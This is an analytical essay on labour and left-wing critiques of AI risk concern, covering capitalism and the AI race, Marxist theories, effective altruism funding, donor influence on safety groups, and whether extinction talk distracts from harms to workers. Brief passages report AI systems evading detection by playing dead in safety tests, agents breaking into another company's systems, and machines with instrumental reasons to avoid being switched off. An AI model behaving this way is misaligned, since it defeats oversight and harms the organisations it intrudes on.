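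Bostrom's story rests on the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more computers, energy and materials, and harder to reach if somebody switches the machine off. AI risk writers call this "instrumental convergence". It implies that a machine with a fixed, open-ended goal would have reasons to acquire resources even if its makers weren't competing for market share. It doesn't show that anybody will build such a machine, and Chiang's criticism would have been stronger if he had pressed that point.

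### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, published on Slate Star Codex. He agreed with much of Chiang's analogy, arguing that evolution favours whatever reproduces, markets whatever makes money and elections whoever wins votes, and that all three leave out most of what people care about. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy spending time with friends offline, he wrote, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligence might similarly understand human values without pursuing them.

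He objected to treating the similarity as evidence against the danger. A fusion power plant would work much like a star, but nobody would argue that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers can therefore never build one.

Alexander, a psychiatrist, objected more strongly to the claim about projection. He had known amateurs who heard a patient say that her husband hated their children, concluded that she secretly hated them herself, and later learned that the husband was abusing them. He added that resemblances between people and their ideas are easy to find, joking that Einstein, a superstar who helped science departments suck up money from the humanities, had naturally imagined stars that suck up everything around them. Hollywood celebrities campaign about global warming, and Hollywood has a record of sexual harassment, but that record is not evidence about whether the planet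 is warming.

Alexander also denied that the fear came from Silicon Valley. Bostrom was at Oxford, Yudkowsky was probably living in Chicago, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking had endorsed the idea before the tycoons did. Alexander was right about the idea, which Good had published in 1965, but less so about the movement, since Thiel was the largest donor to Yudkowsky's institute by 2007.

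If projection explained the fear, the most aggressive executives should be the most frightened, but most of the evidence suggests otherwise. *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Lovely's (2024) *Jacobin* cover story, reported that nearly 700 people had signed the 2023 statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. Most were academics, and only one ran a publicly traded company. Nobody from Amazon or Apple signed, and no Meta executive did. The Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "sentimental nonsense". The heads of OpenAI and other leading AI laboratories did sign, so Chiang may have been right about a few people, but he offered no way to tell.

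Even if the diagnosis of those few is correct, it does not settle whether they had reason to be afraid. Their motives may be a fair reason to discount their worry, but finding out whether the danger is real means examining the arguments for it. Motives matter most when others have to take a person's word. The arguments about superintelligence are public, so people who distrust Musk can check them without relying on him.

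Several of Alexander's readers thought he had misread the essay. One, komponisto, took Chiang to mean that capitalism is dangerous for the same reasons billionaires think AI is, which would leave open whether AI is dangerous. That reading is generous, since the essay treats worry about superintelligence as a failure of imagination. Another, yodelyak, argued that profit-seeking companies were the most likely to build the first self-improving AI, so a society less devoted to profit would also be safer from it. The historian Jill Lepore made a similar connection when she told Scientific American that, in Chiang's view, robots would behave like corporations only because the people who run corporations were having the robots programmed.

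### Profit and the race to build AI

In his article, Lovely interviewed people on both sides and argued at length that competition was pushing companies to take risks that the public had never agreed to bear. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google declared a "code red" and rushed out a rival chatbot, Bard. Google employees had called Bard "a pathological liar" and objected to the release.

Companies with high-minded founders also gave in to commercial pressure. DeepMind's founders worried about what Google would do with their inventions and tried to break away in 2017, but Google raised their pay and they stayed. A developer at a leading laboratory told Lovely that its leaders expected AI to make money unnecessary and wanted profits mainly to attract investors, but the investors then pressed for profits.

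His most dramatic case was OpenAI, whose non-profit board had a legal duty to humanity, not to shareholders. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered jobs to the whole staff, and most of them threatened to accept. Within a week Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The episode shows that the board could not use its formal power against the investors and staff together. It doesn't show a company overruling a safety decision, because, as Lovely noted, the board had acted mainly from mistrust of Altman and not over a particular safety dispute. Although employees can restrain a company, OpenAI's staff helped to remove the board's restraint on it, and they had money at stake because the firing had disrupted a sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

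Prominent AI risk researchers largely accepted this account. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said that AI development was largely driven by "cutting corners on safety", and that he did not think intentions particularly mattered under such competition. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a research institute on AI policy, wrote that anybody worried about capitalism should worry more about AI systems trained to maximise profit running much of the economy. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, thought a perfectly efficient market would have no place for humans, who are "very inefficient creatures for making money". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio saw "a dangerous race between companies".

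People in the AI risk communities knew that markets can behave like badly designed machines before Chiang made the point. Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) described how competition can force companies, armies and governments to sacrifice things they value. By 2025 Kulveit and colleagues had made competition between firms one of the main forces in their account of how people lose power.

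Lovely made a weaker and a stronger version of the claim. One of his headings reads "Capitalism Makes It Worse", which the evidence supports. His last line, "it's capitalism versus humanity", is harder to defend, because a society without private companies could also build dangerous technology carelessly. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax that killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat for years. China's government directs much of the country's AI investment for reasons of security and prestige as well as growth.

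Some of the danger is also technical. Lovely described a program that was meant to remove the errors from a sorted list but deleted the whole list, and another that "played dead" to avoid detection in safety tests. Both came from research on programs that evolve by trial and error, and no customer or investor had asked for either behaviour.

The stronger claim still has some merit. A government has more reason than a firm to hesitate before replacing workers, because the firm keeps the savings while the government has to deal with unemployed citizens. Private money has also set the pace of AI development. Companies invested more than $600 billion in AI between 2020 and 2022, while a September 2022 estimate put the number of full-time AI safety researchers worldwide at about 400. Profit probably explains why the race is so fast and why so few people work on safety, but it explains much less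 about why an advanced AI might be hard to control.

Butterick makes a variant of the claim in *Extinction-level capitalism*, arguing that AI could irreversibly damage liberal democracy simply by working as intended and adding to the existing concentration of capital. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues feared, and it is the version on which labour-focused critics and AI risk researchers disagree least.

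### Two Marxist theories of AI

Marxist scholars start from the relation between people who own machines and people who work with them, but disagree about how powerful the machines might become.

In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff criticised other left-wing writers for two opposite mistakes. According to Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, they thought some writers "minimize" AI by stressing the hidden people who still do much of the work behind automated services. Others "maximize" it and expect the left simply to take over the machines and share out the abundance, as in Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). Dyer-Witheford and his colleagues agreed that companies use talk of automation to intimidate workers. But they argued that companies employ people to clean data so that they will need fewer people later, which means those workers may be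 helping to abolish their own jobs.

Dyer-Witheford and colleagues mainly argued that AI is turning into "the means of cognition". They expected it to become infrastructure like the railways, which changed every business in the nineteenth century, including firms that owned no trains. A handful of companies would own it, because few others have enough data, and everybody else would have to rent the ability to perceive and reason by machine. This would make the owners of capital more independent of labour than any earlier machine had.

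Dyer-Witheford and colleagues also took human-level AI seriously, which few Marxists had done. Marx assumed that only human labour creates new value, and they questioned whether that would hold for a machine with general intelligence. If it didn't, capitalism could in principle carry on without people, who would become "outdated hardware". An AI risk writer might accept nearly all of this, but the machines in *Inhuman Power* need not escape anyone's control, because an economy organised around profit already has no use for people who can't produce it. The book is weaker on timing and likelihood, because it reasons about where capitalism tends to lead without estimating when it would get there. Khreiche also found its treatment of the environment cursory. *Cybernetic Circulation Complex* (Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni, 2026) has since put ecological crisis near the centre of its account of the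 largest American technology companies.

The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli took the opposite view in *The Eye of the Master* (2023), calling the idea that AI might become autonomous "pure fantasy". He based the book on a "labour theory of automation", which he traced through Adam Smith, the computing pioneer Charles Babbage and Marx. According to this theory, employers first divide a job into simple, repetitive steps, and once people are working mechanically, somebody can design a machine to copy the steps. Babbage added that dividing the work also lets an employer calculate exactly what each step costs. Marx concluded that the way bosses organise workers shapes the machines, rather than the reverse.

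Pasquinelli extended this history to machine learning in the concluding chapter, which e-flux published separately. Around 1900 psychologists developed statistical tests to rank people's mental abilities. In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt drew on the statistics of these tests when he designed the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. In Pasquinelli's view, today's AI automates the measurement of workers and so tends to reproduce old judgments about whose work is skilled. He argued that automation had replaced the boss before the worker. Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo still need many drivers and riders, but now use software to direct them.

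Pasquinelli's account fits app-based work well, and it explains how an AI system can harm workers by managing them without taking their jobs, which most AI safety writing leaves out. But he also called the fear that AI will fully replace jobs "misguided", and that claim is harder to defend after the falls in freelance work and junior hiring since 2022, although these are far from full replacement. Nor does his history rule out autonomous AI. Psychologists' original purpose for a statistical method does not limit what engineers can later do with it, just as the origin of a fear does not determine whether the fear is justified.

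### Why the remedies differ

People who agree about competition still disagree about what to do. Cotra wanted the law to restrict companies "very stringently" if they were building something that could kill everyone. Anderljung favoured some regulation of the most capable existing models but thought rules for future ones would be easier to pass. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, took that approach and required companies to share safety test results only for models probably larger than any yet trained. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called such thresholds a "massive carveout". She was right in the case of a warehouse worker whose shifts depend on a small, cheap program, because rules against bad bosses need to cover different software from rules against catastrophe.

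Yudkowsky wanted to put all advanced AI hardware into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, so that no company, army or government could build a superintelligence. Pasquinelli discussed proposals to turn the big companies' data and computing infrastructure into public services, or to replace it with public alternatives. Both would take control away from the companies, but the proposals Pasquinelli discussed would keep the machines running for somebody else's benefit. Neither approach would solve both problems, because public ownership would not by itself make a superintelligence safe and a ban on superintelligence would not help workers such as Uber drivers.

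Pasquinelli doubted that programming ethical rules into AI would help much, because such rules would not change the wage system or the property rights that automation serves. The publisher's summary of *Inhuman Power* goes further and presents communist revolution as the only escape. Neither position offers much help to a union negotiating a contract this year, or to a government deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

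The deepest disagreement is over AI that obeys its developers, which is what much alignment research aims for. Lovely pointed out that a compliant AI with human-level abilities would be "the worker capitalists can only dream of", since it would never tire or need a break. An engineer who completely solved the control problem could therefore enable employers to do without staff. Lovely still saw the control problem as a concern for the left, because an AI that nobody can control would be no use to workers either. He urged socialists to join the argument over how and whether to build advanced AI, and his first book, *Obsolete*, offers a plan for deciding its future democratically.

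## Do funders and politics bias AI risk groups?

Technology fortunes fund most of the organisations in the AI risk debate that Lovely invited socialists to join. For more than a decade, critics have said that this money and the philosophy that attracts it steer AI risk groups away from questions about ownership. A group with rich donors can still be right about superintelligence, but if donors influence what it studies and whom it criticises, that would help explain why wages stayed off the agenda for so long.

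### Srinivasan on poverty and power

In her 2015 London Review of Books essay *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan reviewed *Doing Good Better* by William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. MacAskill wanted donors to compare charities by a common measure, such as years of healthy life, and to ask what would happen without their help. He estimated that a doctor in a poor country might save 300 lives in a career, but that another doctor would have saved most of those patients anyway. He also estimated that a financier who spent $50,000 a year for 40 years on bed nets against malaria would save about 580 people who would otherwise have died.

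Srinivasan accepted that such charities work, and halfway through the book she set up a regular donation to one that MacAskill recommended. But she objected that his calculation assumes everyone else will carry on as before, so he could advise the financier without asking why some people have $50,000 to spare and others cannot afford a net. MacAskill did not discuss debt, trade rules or the exploitation of labour. She wrote that the movement tries to understand power only "to better align itself with it".

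A strike illustrates Srinivasan's point. Suppose 1,000 workers could win a raise worth £1,000 a year each. One worker's choice probably won't change whether the strike succeeds, so a worker who considers only her own effect may keep working, and if they all do that, nobody gets the raise. MacAskill's method can in principle account for this by multiplying the total gain by the chance that one person changes the result. He used this approach to value an Oxford student's decision to run for Parliament at £8 million. But the chance is a guess, and Srinivasan doubted that anybody could put a number on the value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary.

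She was also alarmed by how the method treats extinction. Bostrom had estimated that 10<sup>52</sup> people might live in the future. If that estimate has a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would save an expected 10<sup>52</sup> × 10<sup>−2</sup> × 10<sup>−20</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup>, lives. Srinivasan put this at a hundred billion times the value of saving a billion people, though on these figures it is about a billion trillion times. The conclusion is the same despite this ten-billionfold error, which is a good reason to distrust the calculation. She thought such reasoning flattered Silicon Valley, and named Thiel, Elon Musk and the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn as major supporters of research on existential risk.

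Effective altruists replied that nothing in their principles favours the status quo, a point Srinivasan had conceded. Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher at Oxford, answered in 2016 that he was neither a community nor a state and could decide only what he would do, which might include campaigning to change institutions. Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer argued in 2018 that effective altruists should study how tactics work across whole social movements.

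The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, had already paid for some institutional change in the mid-2010s. It supported criminal justice reform and Fed Up, a campaign by community groups and unions to stop the Federal Reserve raising interest rates while many people were still out of work. These programmes were small beside its work on global health, but they show that a technology billionaire's foundation would sometimes back workers' bargaining power.

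Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, still pays for malaria nets, contrary to Srinivasan's joke that nobody would buy them with a robot apocalypse to halt. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the funder made its largest grant for nets in August 2026 and has promised the charity some of its future gains from AI companies.

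### Crary's case against the method

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School, thought such replies missed the real problem. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (Crary, 2021), she argued that the movement's method keeps it from seeing injustice at all. Effective altruists try to judge from no particular standpoint and add up welfare wherever it occurs. But Crary held that recognising an arrangement as unjust requires knowing its history and paying attention to what it is like to live under it. Adding unions or protest movements to the list of things to measure would therefore not help, because measurement leaves out what makes them worth supporting.

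Crary's main example was animal welfare. In 2019 the ratings group Animal Charity Evaluators gave its top two grades to nine organisations. At least eight worked on farmed animals, and six of those mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. Crary argued that this could strengthen the meat companies. She also pointed to the companies' slaughterhouse workers, whom a ranking based on animal suffering does not cover. Many were Latin American immigrants and African American men, and they kept working through the COVID-19 pandemic and fell ill and died at disproportionate rates.

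However, unions also make calculations. An organiser who can afford only one campaign has to estimate which workplace is likelier to vote for a union and how many people would gain. Crary accepted that people should often aim at others' welfare, and denied only that every good can be measured on one scale. That view is defensible, but much milder than her verdict that the movement is a case of "moral corruption". She also claimed that the movement owes its success to being compatible with capitalism, without testing other explanations, such as that it gives a clear answer to students who want to do good.

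Crary turned to AI risk more directly in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023). Many people feel that adding more happy people does not in itself make the world better. Longtermists reject this "intuition of neutrality", so future lives weigh heavily in their calculations. Crary objected that these calculations make a disaster that kills billions but leaves some survivors look comparatively minor. She cited MacAskill's guess that some people would survive 15 degrees of global warming.

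She then asked why longtermists worry more about AI than about climate change, when they accept that climate damage could cause political chaos and so lead to other catastrophes. She suggested that AI looks like a problem their usual tools can solve, whereas solving climate change would require social changes that their billionaire supporters dislike. This is the most specific account of how money could distort the field's priorities, and it was somewhat plausible when AI safety was mostly technical research. It has fit less well since 2023, because groups now demand a halt to AI development, which would cost technology investors a lot of money.

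The fear of AI also doesn't depend on longtermism. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, which could seem urgent even to people who accept the intuition of neutrality, the view that creating new people is morally neutral. Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, accepts that extinction would be terrible. But he thinks helping people out of poverty is about as likely as anything else to improve the far future, and is worth doing anyway. Crary rejected this compromise because it keeps the detached method, but Singer's position shows that effective altruists need not put AI first.

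### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres thought the problem started much earlier. In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, they asked why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly any intellectual task. They blamed seven overlapping ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, whose initials spell TESCREAL. The least familiar are Extropianism, which flourished in the late 1980s and 1990s, and cosmism, whose modern followers hope that people will merge with machines and spread through space.

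According to Gebru and Torres, the seven ideologies share a vision of vastly improving the human species, or creating its successor, with the help of AGI. They traced this vision to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which wanted to improve humanity through selective breeding. They argued that the movement to build AGI has kept many of the eugenicists' prejudices, that its products harm marginalised people and centralise power, and that its talk of "safety" helps it avoid accountability. They proposed building systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test properly, instead of trying to build a machine that does everything.

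Some of the history supports the critics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Ben Goertzel, a transhumanist who wrote a cosmist manifesto, helped popularise the term AGI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had once worked for Goertzel. DeepMind's founders approached Thiel at a Singularity Summit, and he became an early investor. As for prejudice, Crary quoted the longtermist Nick Beckstead, who argued in his 2013 thesis that saving lives in rich countries matters substantially more than in poor ones because people in rich countries are more innovative. Beckstead later added a note denying that he thought such lives intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally put poorer countries first.

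The history does much less to explain why companies build AGI. In 1955, decades before the Extropians, computer scientists proposed to simulate every feature of intelligence, and Good published his idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Companies also want a machine that can do most jobs because they now pay people to do them, so a Marxist could explain the AGI race without mentioning cosmism.

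The label also covers people who strongly disagree with one another. Hughes was a transhumanist who wanted a basic income and public health care, and he accused Thiel's allies of taking over his association. Yudkowsky helped to found one of the seven movements and now wants to stop the race to build AGI, in which other members of the bundle are competing. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asked whether the term is informative. It helps historians trace who met whom, but it doesn't show whether a given member wants to build AGI or ban it. Globaia, which published a simplified guide to the paper, noted that not everyone associated with the seven ideologies holds all the views described.

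An idea with a bad origin can still be true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical method of regression, which union economists use to show that employers underpay women. Gebru and Torres could fairly answer that they allege continuing prejudice and not only a bad origin, but then their case has to rest on what AI companies and risk groups do today.

### Who has paid for AI safety

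Funding was small at first. Peter Thiel was the best-known backer in the 2000s, when a few large gifts kept the Singularity Institute going. Open Philanthropy then became the biggest donor, using money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Some of these donors also invested in AI companies.

| Year | Who paid | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million gift |
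| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million grant |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum | Future of Life Institute | Cryptocurrency worth about $665 million |
| 2021 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | Anthropic | $124 million investment |
| 2022 | Bankman-Fried's companies | Anthropic | About $500 million investment |
| 2022 | Bankman-Fried's Future Fund | Organisations that MacAskill led, advised or had ties with | About $36 million in grants |
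| 2022–23 | Open Philanthropy | Center for AI Safety | About $10 million in grants |
| By 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems | $36 million grant |

Estimates of the total wealth behind effective altruism have been unreliable. Crary cited estimates of $46 billion in mid-2021 and $30 billion in May 2022, both of which included Bankman-Fried's fortune, which collapsed in November 2022. Actual giving was a little over $400 million a year, which went to work on malaria and farm animals as well as AI.

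The sums may soon be far larger. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, it has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, which would be worth about $75 billion at that valuation. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, a promise that Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026) valued at $113 billion and described as non-binding. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). If a tenth of that went to effective altruist causes, they would receive ten times what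 the movement was giving them a few years ago.

Some personal ties are just as close. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director, joined OpenAI's board when the foundation made its 2017 grant. The foundation disclosed that he shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky went to work there. No evidence shows that anybody acted improperly, but a trade unionist would ask to replace a factory inspector who had the same ties to the factory's owner.

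Kevin Bass (2026), a hostile commentator, argued in September that METR, a non-profit that tests what new AI models can do, cannot judge Anthropic fairly because a foundation that holds Anthropic shares pays for much of the field, including journalism about AI catastrophe. He exaggerated when he said METR was on Anthropic's payroll. A grant from a shareholder is not a payment from the company, and one of METR's largest gifts, $17 million in 2024, came through the Audacious Project, which pools money from many philanthropists.

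People inside the field have also noticed this dependence. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), the grantmaker Austin Chen asked what would happen to AI safety if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted thought the chance of this was at least 10%. Chen suspected that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depended heavily on AI, as that of the companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation plainly does. The people who pay to find faults in AI companies would therefore lose much of their money if those faults were serious enough to sink the companies.

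### How the field chooses its members

Donors can hire people who already agree with them, so they rarely need to tell researchers what to think. In the published version of their study (2024), Ahmed and colleagues argued that how the community recruits people and how it produces knowledge reinforce each other. A student might read a web forum, take careers advice from 80,000 Hours, enter an essay competition, win a grant, and then write the forum posts that the next student reads. Members go on to jobs in companies, universities and government, and carry the same assumptions into policy.

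This recruitment pattern is real, but trade unions, churches and sociology departments recruit in a similar way. Evidence that dissenters lose out would show a harmful bias, but that evidence is mixed. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI, and most of the six winners argued that the danger was smaller or further off than the community believed. A foundation that wanted only agreement would not have paid for them. But the winners disputed probabilities, and none asked who should own the machines. A labour-focused critic could fairly say that the contest was not open to doubts about ownership.

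### Do groups criticise their donors' companies?

If funding decided positions, the groups with donors or friends at Anthropic should have been the slowest to criticise it, and there is some sign that they were. Fortune (2026) reported on a researcher who resigned that September and wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "Neither company is acting responsibly". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the dangers well but had locked themselves into a race because they trusted no rival to be as careful. Fortune noted that Anthropic had mostly escaped such public rebukes, while OpenAI received most of the criticism. OpenAI had also given people more to criticise, such as the struggle over its board, so favouritism is only one explanation.

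Anthropic had critics inside the effective altruism movement. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the EA Forum, described Anthropic's governance as weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and accused the company of hiding clauses in severance agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it. PauseAI, many of whose members came from effective altruism, also protested outside the company's offices.

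The clearest test came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company", that it warns of self-improving AI while racing to build it, and that it uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills and of dropping, in February 2026, its promise to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

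Several signatories were attacking a company that their own backers had helped to fund. Open Philanthropy had supported the Center and MIRI, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks signed for the Center and Nate Soares for MIRI. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and led Anthropic's first large funding round, yet the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, both signed. McMahan, who had defended effective altruism against Srinivasan, signed too. Torres, listed as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist", signed alongside Soares, whose organisation is central to the TESCREAL bundle.

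Money may still affect who speaks up. None of the 92 signatories named on the statement's website lists an affiliation with Coefficient Giving, METR or Redwood Research, though their staff may be among the others who signed. These organisations also have another reason to be tactful, because testing a company's models usually requires its cooperation. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate. The Future of Life Institute doesn't need such access and has Buterin's cryptocurrency money, so it can be blunt.

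Criticising one company can also help its competitors. Hendrycks became a safety adviser to Musk's company xAI in 2023, for a salary of one dollar. One of xAI's co-founders signed the statement, as did a co-founder of Hugging Face and several investors and engineers who want AI companies to release their models openly. Anthropic does not release its models this way. The signatories may all be sincere, and the statement's factual claims can be checked against Anthropic's policies. But the list of signatories is better evidence that AI risk groups will attack a company their donors own than that these groups are entirely free of commercial interests.

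People in the field do not act as a political bloc either. In June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* described AI safety advocates as divided over whether a draft federal law, with $100 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, was good enough. Two months later, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reported that OpenAI employees' election donations had gone against their boss's side, although many owned shares in the company.

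The signatories included the chief executive of the Authors Guild, a former chair of Britain's Society of Authors and a campaigner for fair payment for the work that companies use to train AI. In the statement, they condemned Anthropic for seeking power but did not mention anyone's job or pay.

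## Does talk of extinction draw attention from harm to workers?

In 2023, critics argued that open letters about AI catastrophe neglected workers and drew attention and money away from present harms. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had made a version of this distraction argument in 2016, when they warned that misplaced fears about AI could send resources to the wrong problems. The argument became common only after two open letters in the spring of 2023.

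### The letters and the replies

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It asked, "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?", and said "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. It also called for well-funded institutions to help society cope with economic disruption. Daron Acemoglu and Andrew Yang, who had run for president promising a basic income, both signed. One footnote cited a study of how language models might affect American jobs, along with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which described language models as stringing words together without understanding them.

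The linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell did not welcome the open letter's citation of their paper. In their reply of 31 March, quoted at length in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, they listed "worker exploitation and massive data theft" first among present dangers and said these enriched a handful of companies. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and "preventing exploitative labor practices", according to *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a summary published by Gebru's institute, DAIR. In a passage that Axbom (2023) shared the same day, they called it "dangerous to distract ourselves" with fantasies of an AI utopia or apocalypse.

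Both sides had mentioned workers, but they disagreed about what was happening to them. The people who signed the pause letter treated job losses as a coming disruption that society should prepare for. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues refused to "adapt" to it, because they saw the race to build larger systems as a series of decisions "driven by the profit motive", which people could make differently. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, made a similar objection, accepting that AI would affect workers but not in the way the pause letter implied. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

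Critics had more to object to in the second letter, the one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May. It ranked the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war and did not mention jobs. But the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that it was crucial to address harms people were already feeling. Dan Hendrycks gave malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as examples there.

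Most of the people who signed the pause letter wanted to restrain AI companies. People who ran those companies also signed the extinction statement, which made it easier for critics to suspect a motive. Goudarzi (2023) reported Bender's view that the statement served "to distract everyone from their practices". That August, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, wrote in Scientific American that programs for managing staff were already subjecting workers to ordinary wage theft. Bender was still making the argument in May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies' warnings drew attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of labour, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

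The argument contains three separate claims: talk of extinction makes the public care less about workers, shifts research money, and leads lawmakers to neglect worker protection. Surveys can test the first claim, but the second requires evidence from budgets, and the third requires evidence from political agendas and laws.

### What the public worries about

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether the claim holds for the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments on 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI catastrophe, a second read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read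 none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in topic and not in writing quality.

The participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how reading about catastrophe changed these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, of which three or four would probably look significant by chance.

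| What people rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked this way | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked this way | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

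Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe. In the first experiment, it also made them think AI was more capable of causing present harms, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. Only the 0.42-point fall in May fits that argument, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the correction and did not recur in June. The June participants were all American, however, so the experiments don't quite rule out an effect on British readers.

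People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that the present harms were more likely. Job losses were among their most pressing concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want more public involvement in governing AI, found that messages about extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation either. They blamed people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth, and the lack of any link to their own lives. Concern rose when messages dealt with nearer harms such as losing work. Talk of extinction therefore seems unlikely to draw much public worry away from those harms.

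Hoes and Gilardi measured people's views immediately after they read five headlines, and a year of such headlines might have a different effect. Their category of present harms also combines jobs with bias and misinformation, which could hide a change in concern for workers. More fundamentally, people can stay worried about a problem that newspapers have stopped covering. Gebru and other campaigners complained about coverage in a letter published in Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, arguing that technology executives and their public relations departments had long defined how the media report on the risks. Testing whether coverage of workers has suffered would require counting stories about AI and work before and after the spring of 2023 and comparing them with coverage of other subjects. Until someone does this, the best evidence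 is that the public has not stopped worrying about present harms.

### Money, and two fields that rarely meet

Critics who say AI safety takes money from research on workers need to show what its donors would otherwise have funded. A foundation that funds AI safety because it fears extinction might have chosen malaria nets or pandemic research instead. Research on present harms has mostly had different backers. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others, funded the launch of Gebru's institute, DAIR. On 1 November 2023, when the risk of extinction from AI was prominent in the news, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for AI that serves the public, with workers among the intended beneficiaries.

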